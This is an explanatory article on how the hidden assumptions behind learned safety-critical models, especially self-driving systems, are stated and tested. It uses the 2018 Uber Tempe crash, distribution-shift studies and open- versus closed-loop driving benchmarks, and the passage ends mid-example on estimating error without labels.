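# Knowing when a learned system works or breaks: stating and checking the assumptions behind self-driving cars and other safety-critical models

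## What a learned system assumes about the world

Engineers build a learned model by fitting a program's behaviour to example data instead of writing it out as rules. Such models detect pedestrians in camera images, read medical scans and help control aircraft. They perform well only under certain conditions, and anyone who relies on them has to know which. An assumption here is a condition on the world, the sensors, other people or another part of the system that must hold for a claim about the system to be true. Developers state some assumptions in advance, and investigators discover others after an accident.

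In one well-documented example, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the car. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet. The software labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object, a vehicle again and later a bicycle, but never a pedestrian. It registered an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left but still did not brake hard, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

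Four features of the design become assumptions when one writes them as statements about the world:

1. *People on foot cross at crosswalks.* The software gave a pedestrian anywhere else no goal of crossing the road.
2. *An object keeps its label while the car tracks it.* At each change of label the software dropped the object's earlier positions and started again.
3. *An alarm that calls for hard braking can wait a second.* Uber built in the delay because it worried about false alarms.
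4. *An attentive operator will step in.* The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact.

None of the four assumptions appears in Uber's stated limits on testing, which covered speed, type of road, weather and road surface. The car was inside all of those limits and its sensors reported no fault. Uber's procedures required operators to watch the road, but nothing in the car raised an alarm when they did not. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. People in the company knew that the first assumption was false. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber's training course prepared them for it.

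### Training and testing

Engineers usually train an object-recognition model on labelled examples, which are images or sensor recordings each paired with the answer the model should give, such as "pedestrian". A loss function measures how far the model's outputs are from those answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters, which can number in the billions, to reduce the loss. Engineers hold back some examples from training, and the share of these that the finished model gets wrong is its test error.

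A low test error is evidence only that the model will do about as well on new cases from the same source, mixed in the same proportions. Mathematicians have proved bounds on the expected error on new data, but these bounds depend on conditions that don't hold in practice. A National Academies committee of engineers and computer scientists made this point in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US study of learned models in machines whose failure can hurt people.

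A conventional component has a written specification, but the National Academies committee treats a learned component's training examples as its specification. The committee says this is why so many conditions go unwritten. For example, the training pictures may all come from daytime without anyone writing "works in daylight." A model can also learn to rely on a pattern that nobody intended. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Testing it on held-back photographs of the same snowy bears would never reveal this, because the snow helps there too.

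It is also hard to state a learned system's assumptions after it has been built. A rule that inputs must resemble the training data is difficult to apply to images, because every image is far from every other when compared by raw pixels. Many projects also reuse data that someone gathered for another purpose, with no stated boundaries.

### The parts of a driving system

Engineers commonly divide a driving system into a few jobs. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels. Prediction estimates where each object may go next. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns these into steering and braking. If the system cannot continue, the fallback takes over, which is a driver, a remote worker or a safe stop. Several of these parts may be learned. The committee reproduces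 a typical layout with eight vision components in perception alone.

The Tempe data show how much each part of the software depends on the one before it. Uber's software predicted an object's path from its goal and tracking history. The goal depended on the label, since a vehicle in a lane will normally continue along it. Prediction therefore required a correct and stable label, but the label was neither. At 2.6 seconds before impact, a new label, "bicycle", erased the tracking history, and the software predicted that the object would stay where it was. A tenth of a second later, with the label unchanged, it predicted that the bicycle would travel along the lane to the left of the car. Neither predicted path crossed the car's own, so the planner had no reason to slow down. At 1.5 seconds, it had a route around the pedestrian on the right. By 1.2 seconds, she had walked into that route, and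 avoiding a collision then depended on the operator, who was looking at the centre console.

Prediction, planning and emergency braking all worked as designed here, but their design did not suit a perception component that kept changing the pedestrian's label. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, to allow for people crossing mid-block, and to brake without the delay. In a simulation of the crash with the newer software, the car recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The developer's simulation replayed one known crash, so it shows that the changes work in that case but provides little evidence about other crashes.

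Some developers now replace the chain with a single "end-to-end" network that turns raw images into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that competitors of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, increasingly rely on such networks. Waymo objects that nobody can easily see how such a network reaches a decision. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a different approach, in which the company trains large "teacher" models, transfers what they have learned to smaller models that run in the car, and has a separate layer check each path that the driving model proposes. Waymo has a commercial interest in criticizing end-to-end networks, but without a boundary between perception and prediction, engineers have no obvious place to record what one needs from the other. A checking layer does not remove this difficulty.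 Waymo (2026) describes its layer as AI-based, so it too works only under certain conditions.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. The National Academies committee distinguishes three causes.

The training data may leave out some of the conditions in which the system has to work. A network that learned to recognize stop signs from clear photographs will have trouble with the same signs in harsh weather or bad light.

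*Simulation in place of reality.* Developers simulate near-fatal crossings because nobody can stage thousands of them on a real street, but a simulated pedestrian may look or move differently from a real one. The same gap affects tests. Volvo simulated how its factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would have handled the Tempe crash. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variants and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation used ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a steady pace. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, gives the result some support. A standard Volvo of the same model, driven at a dummy pushing a bicycle, either missed it or slowed substantially before impact.

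Minimising average error trades accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on frequent ones, so the average error rises if the rare cases become common. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians by day and 10 percent at night, and night scenes make up 5 percent of the test data. Its test error is 1.45 percent. In a fleet that meets half its pedestrians after dark, the same detector's error rises to 5.5 percent, although the model has not changed.

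Some of these causes are easier to predict than others. An engineer who has recorded the error separately for day and night can calculate the 5.5 percent before any car leaves the depot, but has no error figure to use for conditions that are missing from the data.

### The operational design domain and the driver

Developers write down some conditions, mainly in the operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the roads, areas, speeds, weather and times of day for which they designed the system. The US Department of Transportation introduced the idea in 2016, in its first policy on automated vehicles. Uber's domain in Tempe covered mapped routes at up to 45 mph, by day or night, but excluded highways, heavy rain and snow.

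Uber enforced these conditions unevenly. The software would not engage away from a mapped route, but the operator had to judge rain and snow. Neither arrangement covered people crossing mid-block, because a domain of this kind describes places and weather and includes little about what other people do or what one component needs from another. Even within the domain, a car can meet something new. The committee calls a public road an "open world", where a car will eventually encounter a kind of vehicle or obstacle that was in none of its training examples.

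A driverless car also has to detect when it has left its domain, so it needs a runtime monitor, a separate check that signals when a condition no longer holds. The committee points out that this monitor may itself rely on a learned model. For example, a car restricted to freeways in good daytime weather might use a camera and a learned model to detect fog, and that model also makes mistakes.

Who is responsible for noticing a problem depends on the class of system. SAE International, an engineering society, sorts vehicles into six levels. Levels 0 to 2 provide driver assistance. The car may steer and brake, but a human driver watches the road and remains responsible throughout. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system does all the driving within its domain. Level 3 requires a person to be ready to take over on request, Level 4 needs no human intervention inside the domain, and Level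 5 has no restrictions on where or when the car drives. Uber was aiming for Level 4, but its test car was at an in-between stage, in which software did all the driving and an operator was there to catch its mistakes.

A human supervisor can sometimes catch failures caused by assumptions that nobody thought of, but only while paying attention. Research that the NTSB reviewed suggests that people are worse at spotting failures in a system that rarely fails. If the NTSB is right about the mechanism, operators become less attentive as the software improves. The Tempe operator spent 34 percent of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console.

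### Four sorts of assumption and the claims they support

The assumptions behind a self-driving car concern its environment, its sensors, other people's behaviour, or other components of the system. The Uber test car provides an example of each kind, and Uber treated these assumptions very differently.

| Sort of assumption | Example in Tempe | What Uber did about it before the crash |
|---|---|---|
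| Environment | The road still matches the map | The software compared sensor readings with the map throughout the drive |
| Sensors | No other radar disturbs the car's own | Uber had Volvo's collision avoidance switch off during automated driving, since its radar used the same frequencies |
| Other people's behaviour | Pedestrians cross at crosswalks | It trained operators to expect jaywalkers but did not change the software |
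| Other components | Labels are stable; the operator is watching | It discarded the history at each new label; a camera filmed operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the video |

The operator belongs in the last row because the design gave her a function to perform, even though she was a person. The pedestrian had no such function and no obligation to behave in a way the software could handle. The second row also shows that a measure protecting one assumption can leave others less protected. Switching off Volvo's system kept the radar signals free of interference, but it also removed an independent braking system that might have saved the pedestrian when perception and the operator both failed.

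A safety claim has the form *if A holds, then G*, where A is the list of assumptions and G is the guarantee about what the system will do. Much of a safety case, the developer's structured argument that a system is safe, consists of such claims with evidence for each. The system can still do the wrong thing if A is false, or if A is true but G does not follow from it.

Let A be "the operator is watching the road" and G be "she can prevent the crash or soften it". Investigators could examine separately whether A held and whether G followed from it. Four days after the crash, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer who stood with a bicycle under the same street lighting. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet, though a driver who didn't know to look for her would probably have seen her later. From the sight lines and braking tests, the NTSB worked out that an attentive operator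 would have had between two and four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. So G very likely followed from A, but A was false.

Now let A be Uber's written test limits and G be "the software avoids pedestrians". Every limit held and the car hit a pedestrian, so this time A did not imply G. If we add "pedestrians cross only at crosswalks" to A, the same crash is again a case of a false assumption. How we classify the failure depends on how many of the assumptions are written down. Writing down more of them helps because someone who knows the streets can read the list and object to any that are false.

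A claim of this form also doesn't specify what happens when A is false. The car may still do well, by luck or because a human steps in, so people can mistake a good record for proof that A is true. Uber's fleet, for example, had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the fatal crash there in 2018.

When components work in a chain, the guarantee of one supplies an assumption of the next. For example, the perception team guarantees that its component assigns stable labels, and the prediction team relies on that assumption. If the two teams do not compare their lists of guarantees and assumptions, nobody is responsible for mismatches between them. Teams may also be tempted to assume so much that the guarantee becomes trivial, such as guaranteeing that a car is safe only in an empty car park at noon, where almost any car is safe.

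### Percy Liang's research proposal

Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, described the problem in similar terms in 2015, before any of the events above, in a grant application for *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, recommended $255,160 for the project and has the text on its project page. Liang argued that safe deployment has to rest on "well-understood, realistic, and empirically testable assumptions", and that there were three barriers to this.

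Learning methods fit only the outputs in the training data, so a driving system could pass its validation tests without capturing the human values behind those outputs. The methods also handle only a single specified set of test conditions, which gives little basis for predicting how a car that drives well on most days will behave in a natural disaster. Finally, most systems cannot detect when an assumption is broken, and they keep making predictions for inputs far outside their scope. Liang traced much of the difficulty behind these problems to a tacit assumption that training and testing conditions are similar. A sensor that stops working is enough to break this assumption, and the system often gives no sign that it is failing.

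A standard algorithm seeks low average error on one distribution. Liang proposed algorithms that consider a whole family of distributions, find the one on which the model does worst, and adjust the model to reduce that worst error, which is called minimax optimisation. If the conditions in use belong to the family, then, sampling error aside, the model's error will not exceed that worst value. Someone still has to choose the family and find out whether it includes the conditions on the road, so the proposal included tests during operation that would detect a broken assumption and trigger a fallback. It also aimed for models that recover the process behind the data instead of only matching its outputs.

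An early product of the grant shows the appeal and limits of this approach. *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016) describes a method that Khani and colleagues built for translating questions into logical form. The method either answers or abstains, and every answer it gives is guaranteed to be correct "under modeling assumptions". It worked on a standard set of questions about US geography. Driving has no equivalent of that question set, and a moving car that abstains by stopping in traffic creates another risk.

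In an interview with Marquart (2018), in *Transparent and Interpretable AI*, Liang complained that average accuracy "is not a good interface for AI safety". Someone who knows only that a system is 80 percent reliable can't tell which answers to distrust.

### How engineers now see the gap

A decade after Liang's proposal, the National Academies committee found that the problem was still unsolved. The best image classifier it cited correctly names the object in 97.0 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard benchmark. That is an error rate of 3.0 percent, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is one in a billion. The committee believes existing learning methods cannot close that gap by themselves.

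The two figures measure slightly different things. A benchmark error is a wrong label for a single photograph, whereas a car records the same object many times. If errors on successive pictures were independent, the probability of six wrong labels in a row would be 0.03 to the sixth power, or less than one in a billion. But independence is another assumption, and it can fail because whatever makes an object hard to recognise in one frame is usually still there in the next. In Tempe, the system mislabelled the woman for more than five seconds despite new readings from radar and lidar.

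The committee attributes part of the problem to machine learning researchers and safety engineers rarely talking to each other. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, a committee member, says in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) that machine learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired the committee, adds that safety engineers restrict the domain until they can reach the performance they need, while machine learning researchers want one model that works everywhere. In terms of A and G, safety engineers are willing to lengthen A to get a firm G, while machine learning researchers would rather have no A.

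Many of the committee's recommendations concern the system around the model. Designers should expect errors and add sensors that fail in different circumstances, along with safeguards that detect a probable mistake and switch to a more reliable backup. The model should also output an estimate of its uncertainty, and the car should use it when deciding how to drive. If the vision system cannot identify something 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and gather more information. In Tempe, the label switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "other" for about a second, a clear sign of uncertainty, but the car continued at almost 45 mph.

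The committee described the field as of the end of 2024. By August 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 200 million miles without a driver, Axios reported. This is consistent with the committee's diagnosis, which is about learned components, because a system can be much more reliable than the learned components inside it. But it shifts the focus to the design around those components and the conditions under which that design works.

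Some of those conditions are hard to check in advance. To measure how well a detector for unfamiliar objects works, engineers hold back some objects they already know about, treat them as new, and count how many the detector flags. The result applies on the road only if those objects are representative of the unfamiliar objects the car will meet, and the National Academies committee states that nobody can test this before deployment. The check on whether a car has left its domain has a similar weakness, because its measured error depends on how well the test examples cover the ways of leaving. The committee suggests a modest remedy, which is to have independent teams specify and collect the test data, since they are less likely to share the same blind spots.

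## Image classifiers and driving networks tested a second time

A test error comes with a mathematical guarantee, and its assumptions are easy to write down. Take some source of examples, such as all the pictures a car's camera will record in service, each paired with its correct label. The model's true error is the probability that it gets a fresh example from this source wrong. Nobody can observe that probability directly, so engineers draw *n* examples from the source and count the mistakes. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a bound on how far the measured error can be from the true one:

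P(|test error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

For 95 percent confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε, which gives √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 examples, ε is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If a model gets 300 of the 10,000 wrong, its true error is probably between 1.6 and 4.4 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

The bound holds for any model and any source of examples, so an engineer can use it without knowing how the network works. But it has three conditions. The test examples must be independent, which 10,000 consecutive frames from one drive are not. They must come from the same source as the inputs the model will receive in use. And the developers must choose the model without looking at the test examples. This last condition has some leeway, because a team that fixes 1,000 models in advance and tests them all on the same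 10,000 examples gets a margin of 2.3 points that covers every model. But in practice developers use the results to design the next model, and then this simple calculation no longer applies.

Even when all three conditions hold, a test of this size can't establish the reliability that safety engineers want. A model that makes no mistakes in 10,000 examples could still have a true error rate as high as 0.03 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The National Academies committee's baseline for safety-critical systems was one in a billion.

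### New pictures from the old recipe

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined what happens when the data source changes as little as possible. They used two standard benchmarks. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years, using the same test pictures throughout.

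The team built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as it could. For CIFAR-10, it drew pictures from the same larger collection and matched the mix of keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team did the labelling, which paid students had done for the original. For ImageNet, the team searched Flickr for photographs from a similar period and paid crowd workers to select the ones that showed the named object. The new test sets had 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

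Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent.

- *Chance.* A sample of 10,000 pictures gives a margin of at most 1 point at 95 percent confidence and 2 points at 99.99 percent, so bad luck cannot explain the drop.
- *Tuning to the old test pictures.* If this were the cause, later models should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones, since developers had chosen them after more rounds of testing. In fact each point gained on the old ImageNet set went with 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with 1.7 points. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Tuning that cost every model the same amount would leave no such trace, so the team could not exclude it.
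- *A difference between the sources.* The team favoured this explanation and found a way to test it on ImageNet.

The team built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of Flickr photographs. The versions differed in how often crowd workers had selected each picture as an example of its class. The version closest to the original had an average selection rate of 73 percent, and accuracy on it averaged 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. Accuracy was 3.2 points lower in the version with an average rate of 85 percent, and 2.1 points higher in the one with 93 percent. The labels were correct in all three versions, so the 14-point difference came from a detail of data collection that few people would think to write down.

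The models in this experiment date from 2018 or earlier, so their scores are outdated, but the experiment also measured how closely a source of data can be reproduced. A careful team following the original instructions came close, yet the remaining difference lowered the best ImageNet model's score by more than 10 points. The situations a car encounters on the road are less controlled than the data collection in this experiment.

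### Rare conditions inside an average

Even a test set drawn from the right source can fail to reveal a dangerous weakness. Suppose fog fills 0.2 percent of frames, and a pedestrian detector is wrong on 60 percent of the foggy frames and 1 percent of the others. Its total error is 0.002 × 60 + 0.998 × 1, or about 1.1 percent. If it never failed in fog, its total error would be 1.0 percent. On a test set of 10,000 frames, that is a difference of about a dozen mistakes, well within Hoeffding's margin.

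Engineers could report the error in fog separately if they thought to check it, but 10,000 frames would include only about 20 foggy ones, and the margin for 20 examples is 30 points. To get the margin down to 5 points, they would need about 740 foggy frames, which means sampling roughly 370,000 frames at random or going out to look for fog.

The same effect appears in real driving data. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) tested how well three networks could predict from recorded dashboard video whether the driver would accelerate, brake, go left or go right. The networks' average accuracy ranged from 78.0 to 83.3 percent. All three were right about 90 percent of the time on straight stretches, but only 32 to 51 percent of the time in turns. This weakness was hidden in the averages even though turns are much more common than fog.

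These networks are old, but *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) still describes the pattern as common in deep learning. When a model relies on a shortcut, like the snow in the bear photographs, its accuracy on some groups of examples can be unacceptably low even when its average accuracy is high.

### Equal test error, different behaviour

Two models with the same test error can behave very differently when conditions change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. One example is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of an infection D. Early in an outbreak, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the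 early data determine this difference but not β and D separately. Pairs of values that fit the early data equally well can predict peaks orders of magnitude apart.

Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, so their training data also leave a lot undetermined. To see how much this matters, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets things like the network's starting values. They did something similar with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of pictures. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on heavily distorted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings.

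| Test pictures | ResNet-50: mean accuracy, % (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy, % (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Accuracy fell by different amounts across the copies, whereas distribution shift alone should have lowered it by about the same amount in each. The standard deviation among the ResNet copies was 24 times as large on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on distorted ones. BiT was more accurate than ResNet on every test, so scale raised average accuracy, but it did not reliably make the copies more alike. The spread among BiT copies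 was smaller than among ResNet copies for pixelation but larger for contrast.

The team found the same thing in a system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions that differed only in their random starting values performed similarly on photographs from camera types in the training data, but their performance varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from that data.

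Although both image classifiers are now dated, the experiment implies that a stress test's result applies to only one trained copy. Even if a developer retrains the network on the same data with the same settings and gets the same test error, the new copy may handle blur or an unfamiliar camera differently, so the developer has to repeat the stress tests.

### When accuracy rises on both kinds of data

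Defenders of ordinary testing can reply that test accuracy is still a good way to choose between models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy on held-back data correlated strongly with accuracy under distribution shift across many datasets, including satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. The correlation held across network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. The rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10 sets show the same pattern.

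Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Each picture has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill *s*, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse of Φ to this accuracy gives a linear function of skill, so the transformed accuracies on any two test sets fall on a straight line when plotted against each other. A harder test set has a larger μ, which lowers every classifier's accuracy without changing their order.

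This model assumes that all classifiers find the same pictures hard, and the assumption can fail when they rely on different features. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports an experiment with handwritten digits whose colour was loosely linked to the correct answer. The researchers also made some training labels wrong. With few wrong labels, classifiers that were more accurate on the original data also tended to be more accurate on data with a weaker colour link. With many wrong labels, the correlation turned negative, so the classifiers that did best on the original data tended to do worst on the new data. Satellite images gave a similar result, but the reversal disappeared when the researchers stopped training before the network had fitted all the wrong labels. Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations for some artificial distortions and for pictures of tissue samples.

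The results on random seeds are compatible with those of Miller and colleagues because the two studies compared different ranges of models. Miller and colleagues compared a wide variety, while the other study compared copies of ResNet-50 that all scored within a fraction of a point of each other. Test accuracy can separate a weak classifier from a strong one, but it is little help in choosing between classifiers with nearly the same score.

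A correlation also gives only the order of the models. The most accurate model on the old ImageNet set still ranked third on the new one, but its error rate rose from 17 to 28 percent. To predict the error rate under new conditions, engineers need labelled examples from those conditions or a way of estimating error without labels, which requires further assumptions.

### A driving network changes its own inputs

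If a driving network steers slightly too far left, the camera records the next frame from further left, whereas a classifier's mistake doesn't change the next picture. Engineers can test a driving network in open loop, by comparing its outputs on recorded frames with what a human driver did, or in closed loop, by letting it drive.

Most of these networks learn by imitating recorded human driving, so their training data mainly show the positions human drivers get into. A small error moves the car into positions that are rarer in the data, where the network is less accurate and its next error may be larger.

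Suppose a network makes a steering error on 0.1 percent of frames like those in its training data. On 300 recorded frames, or 30 seconds of driving at ten frames a second, it makes 0.3 errors on average. In the worst case, on a closed-loop drive of the same length, the first error takes the car somewhere unfamiliar and the network gets every later frame wrong. The expected number of errors then rises to about 41, and on drives this short it grows roughly with the square of the drive's length. Real networks recover from many of their errors, but a test on recorded frames gives little information about how often, because the frames all come from the human driver's path.

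Codevilla and colleagues measured the resulting gap in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained 45 networks to predict a steering angle from camera images, varying the amount of data, network depth and training method. Each network then tried 25 times to drive through traffic to a destination. The main tests used a town and weather absent from the training data.

Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between squared steering error on recorded frames and success at driving was only 0.39. (Correlations here are absolute values, so 1 would mean that error predicted success perfectly.) The error therefore accounted for about 15 percent (0.39 squared) of the variation in success. When the recordings also included views from two cameras angled to the sides, the correlation rose to 0.77. Those views resemble what the network would see after drifting off course, so they test whether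 it can recover.

Two of the networks had similar average errors on recorded frames, but one completed most of its trials while the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. Its large errors in turns were brief, so they barely affected its average.

These networks are small by current standards, and they controlled only the steering. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) got a more encouraging result for a single component, the object detector. They ran the same driving system with 16 different detectors, and every measure of detection quality on recorded data correlated strongly with how well the car drove. This gives some support for keeping perception separate from planning, because engineers can then test the detector on its own.

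### Recorded-data scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies of complete driving networks disagree about how useful recorded data are. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar repeated the 2018 experiment in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), using 82 variants of a more modern network on longer and harder routes. The correlations for the two best measures from 2018 fell from about 0.65 to 0.22 and 0.56. The team's own measure, which gives more weight to errors on frames where the network is uncertain, reached 0.69. The comparison somewhat favours the new measure, because the team optimised the weights it uses to combine several kinds of error.

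The most widely used recorded-data benchmark is now NAVSIM. It gives the network one recorded moment and scores the network's four-second plan on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. The other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the plan is. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA. The rank correlation was 0.90 for eight methods. Distance from the human driver's path was a much worse predictor. The figures in the paper's table for seven methods give a rank correlation of about −0.14 (the text has −0.36), and neither value is distinguishable from zero.

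The 0.90 is a large improvement, but with only eight methods, a standard calculation gives a range of roughly 0.55 to 0.98. Aich and colleagues found that the NAVSIM score predicted driving less well than their own measure did across their 82 variants. The comparison with Bench2Drive also had exceptions, including SafeDrive, which had the best NAVSIM marks for avoiding collisions and staying on the road and came third overall, but was only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which Bench2Drive penalises when a car drives too slowly or runs out of time.

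A network can also rank highly and still drive badly. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM's recorded turns, the plans of the four models with NAVSIM scores succeeded 86 to 95 percent of the time. All six models then drove 269 turns in three simulators that recreate real streets from recordings. They passed 36 percent on average, and the best result for any model in any simulator was 68 percent. Replays of the human drives passed 88 to 100 percent. The simulator test used the more lenient rule for success, so a stricter rule would have widened the gap.

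Traffic was not the main difficulty, since collisions with other vehicles caused only about a tenth of the failures. Usually the car left the road or hit something beside it. Some models missed the turn or stalled. The team looked for the cause by intervening in the drives:

1. They turned the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction. In turns that a model otherwise passed, this caused failures in 3 of 17 cases for one model, 5 of 27 for a second and 14 of 44 for a third. Each model was vulnerable to an error in only one direction. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs.
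2. They took turns that models had failed and rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. This rescued 36 of 71. Rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction rescued three.

So these models can plan a turn from a human driver's positions, but they correct too little for small heading errors from their own driving. The size of the errors supports the explanation that errors compound, although the team could not determine what inside the models causes the weak correction.

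Other recent work adds causes unrelated to compounding. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, point out that a planned path can closely match the recorded positions and still be hard for the car's controller to follow. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that recorded-data scores often penalise safe choices that differ from the human driver's.

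### Training in closed loop, and more data

One remedy is to train the network on the situations its own driving leads to. In an older method called DAgger, the network drives, and a teacher labels each position it reaches with the correct response. Gao and colleagues applied this to an open-source lane-keeping model that was not designed for junctions. In one simulator, the released model passed 19 percent of the turns, compared with 51 percent after training on recorded drives and 76 percent after closed-loop training. It also improved in the two simulators not used in its training. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports a smaller gain for another network, whose driving produced many more near-collisions than its training data contained.

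Training the model to return after the car was deliberately pushed off course was less successful. The retrained model recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without the new data. But it did no better on turns it drove without interference, and in one simulator it did worse. It had learned to rely more on the navigation route, which in another simulator was metres away from the lane at corners.

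The best evidence that scale helps comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of increasing size on data from 447,000 hours of human driving. As they used more computing power, both the error on recorded data and the number of failures in simulated closed-loop driving fell. The model failed if it caused a collision or got far ahead of or behind the human driver. The number of failures roughly followed the curve *aCᵇ + K*, where *C* is computing power, *b* is negative and *K* is a floor that more computing power does not remove.

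This finding is compatible with the weak correlations elsewhere because Waymo changed only the scale of one design, whereas most other studies compare networks that differ in many ways at once. A developer who enlarges a single design can probably use recorded-data error as a guide, but the result is not evidence that this works for comparing different designs. The study also doesn't show how scale affects networks that work from camera images, since its models received lists of objects and road features instead.

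The evidence is mixed on how much larger datasets and models improve driving networks that work from images. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites a study in which recorded-data and closed-loop scores both improved by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the data. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that closed-loop gains slowed after about 8,000 training scenes for planners that output a single path, but not for diffusion planners, which can generate many possible paths. Even with 10 billion parameters, Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 passed only 66 percent of the turns in Nvidia's own simulator and 28 percent in another.

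Unusual events are harder still. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports that one recent planner succeeded in 29 percent of 280 simulated safety-relevant scenarios, and in 31 percent with the paper's proposed method. All of these are research models tested in simulators, so their pass rates do not estimate how commercial driverless cars perform. Those cars have real crash records.

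Closed-loop scores also depend on assumptions about the simulator and the controller. In the tests of turning, five models had a "home" simulator, on which their developers had trained them or reported results. These models passed 64 percent of turns there and 36 percent in the other two simulators. Replacing the controller that converts plans into steering halved the number of turns that the team's own model passed in one simulator. A simulator in which cars interact little may hardly test perception. In *Driving on Memory* (2026), a planner without cameras scored 32.2 percent on one closed-loop benchmark, while a similar planner with cameras scored 36.4 percent.

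## Estimating a model's error where there are no labels

A fleet of cars records new driving every day, faster than people can label it by hand with the correct answers. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) concludes that showing statistically that an automated car drives better than a human would take more labelled data than present technical and economic means allow. Engineers would therefore like to estimate a model's error from unlabelled recordings, which they can do only by making an assumption in place of the missing labels.

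### Same recordings, different accuracy

Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian whenever a frame contains an upright shape. Half of the frames in its labelled test data include a pedestrian. An upright shape appears in 90 percent of those frames and in 30 percent of the others, so the detector is right 80 percent of the time and reports a pedestrian in 60 percent of frames. In a new city it reports one in 84 percent of frames. At least two explanations fit:

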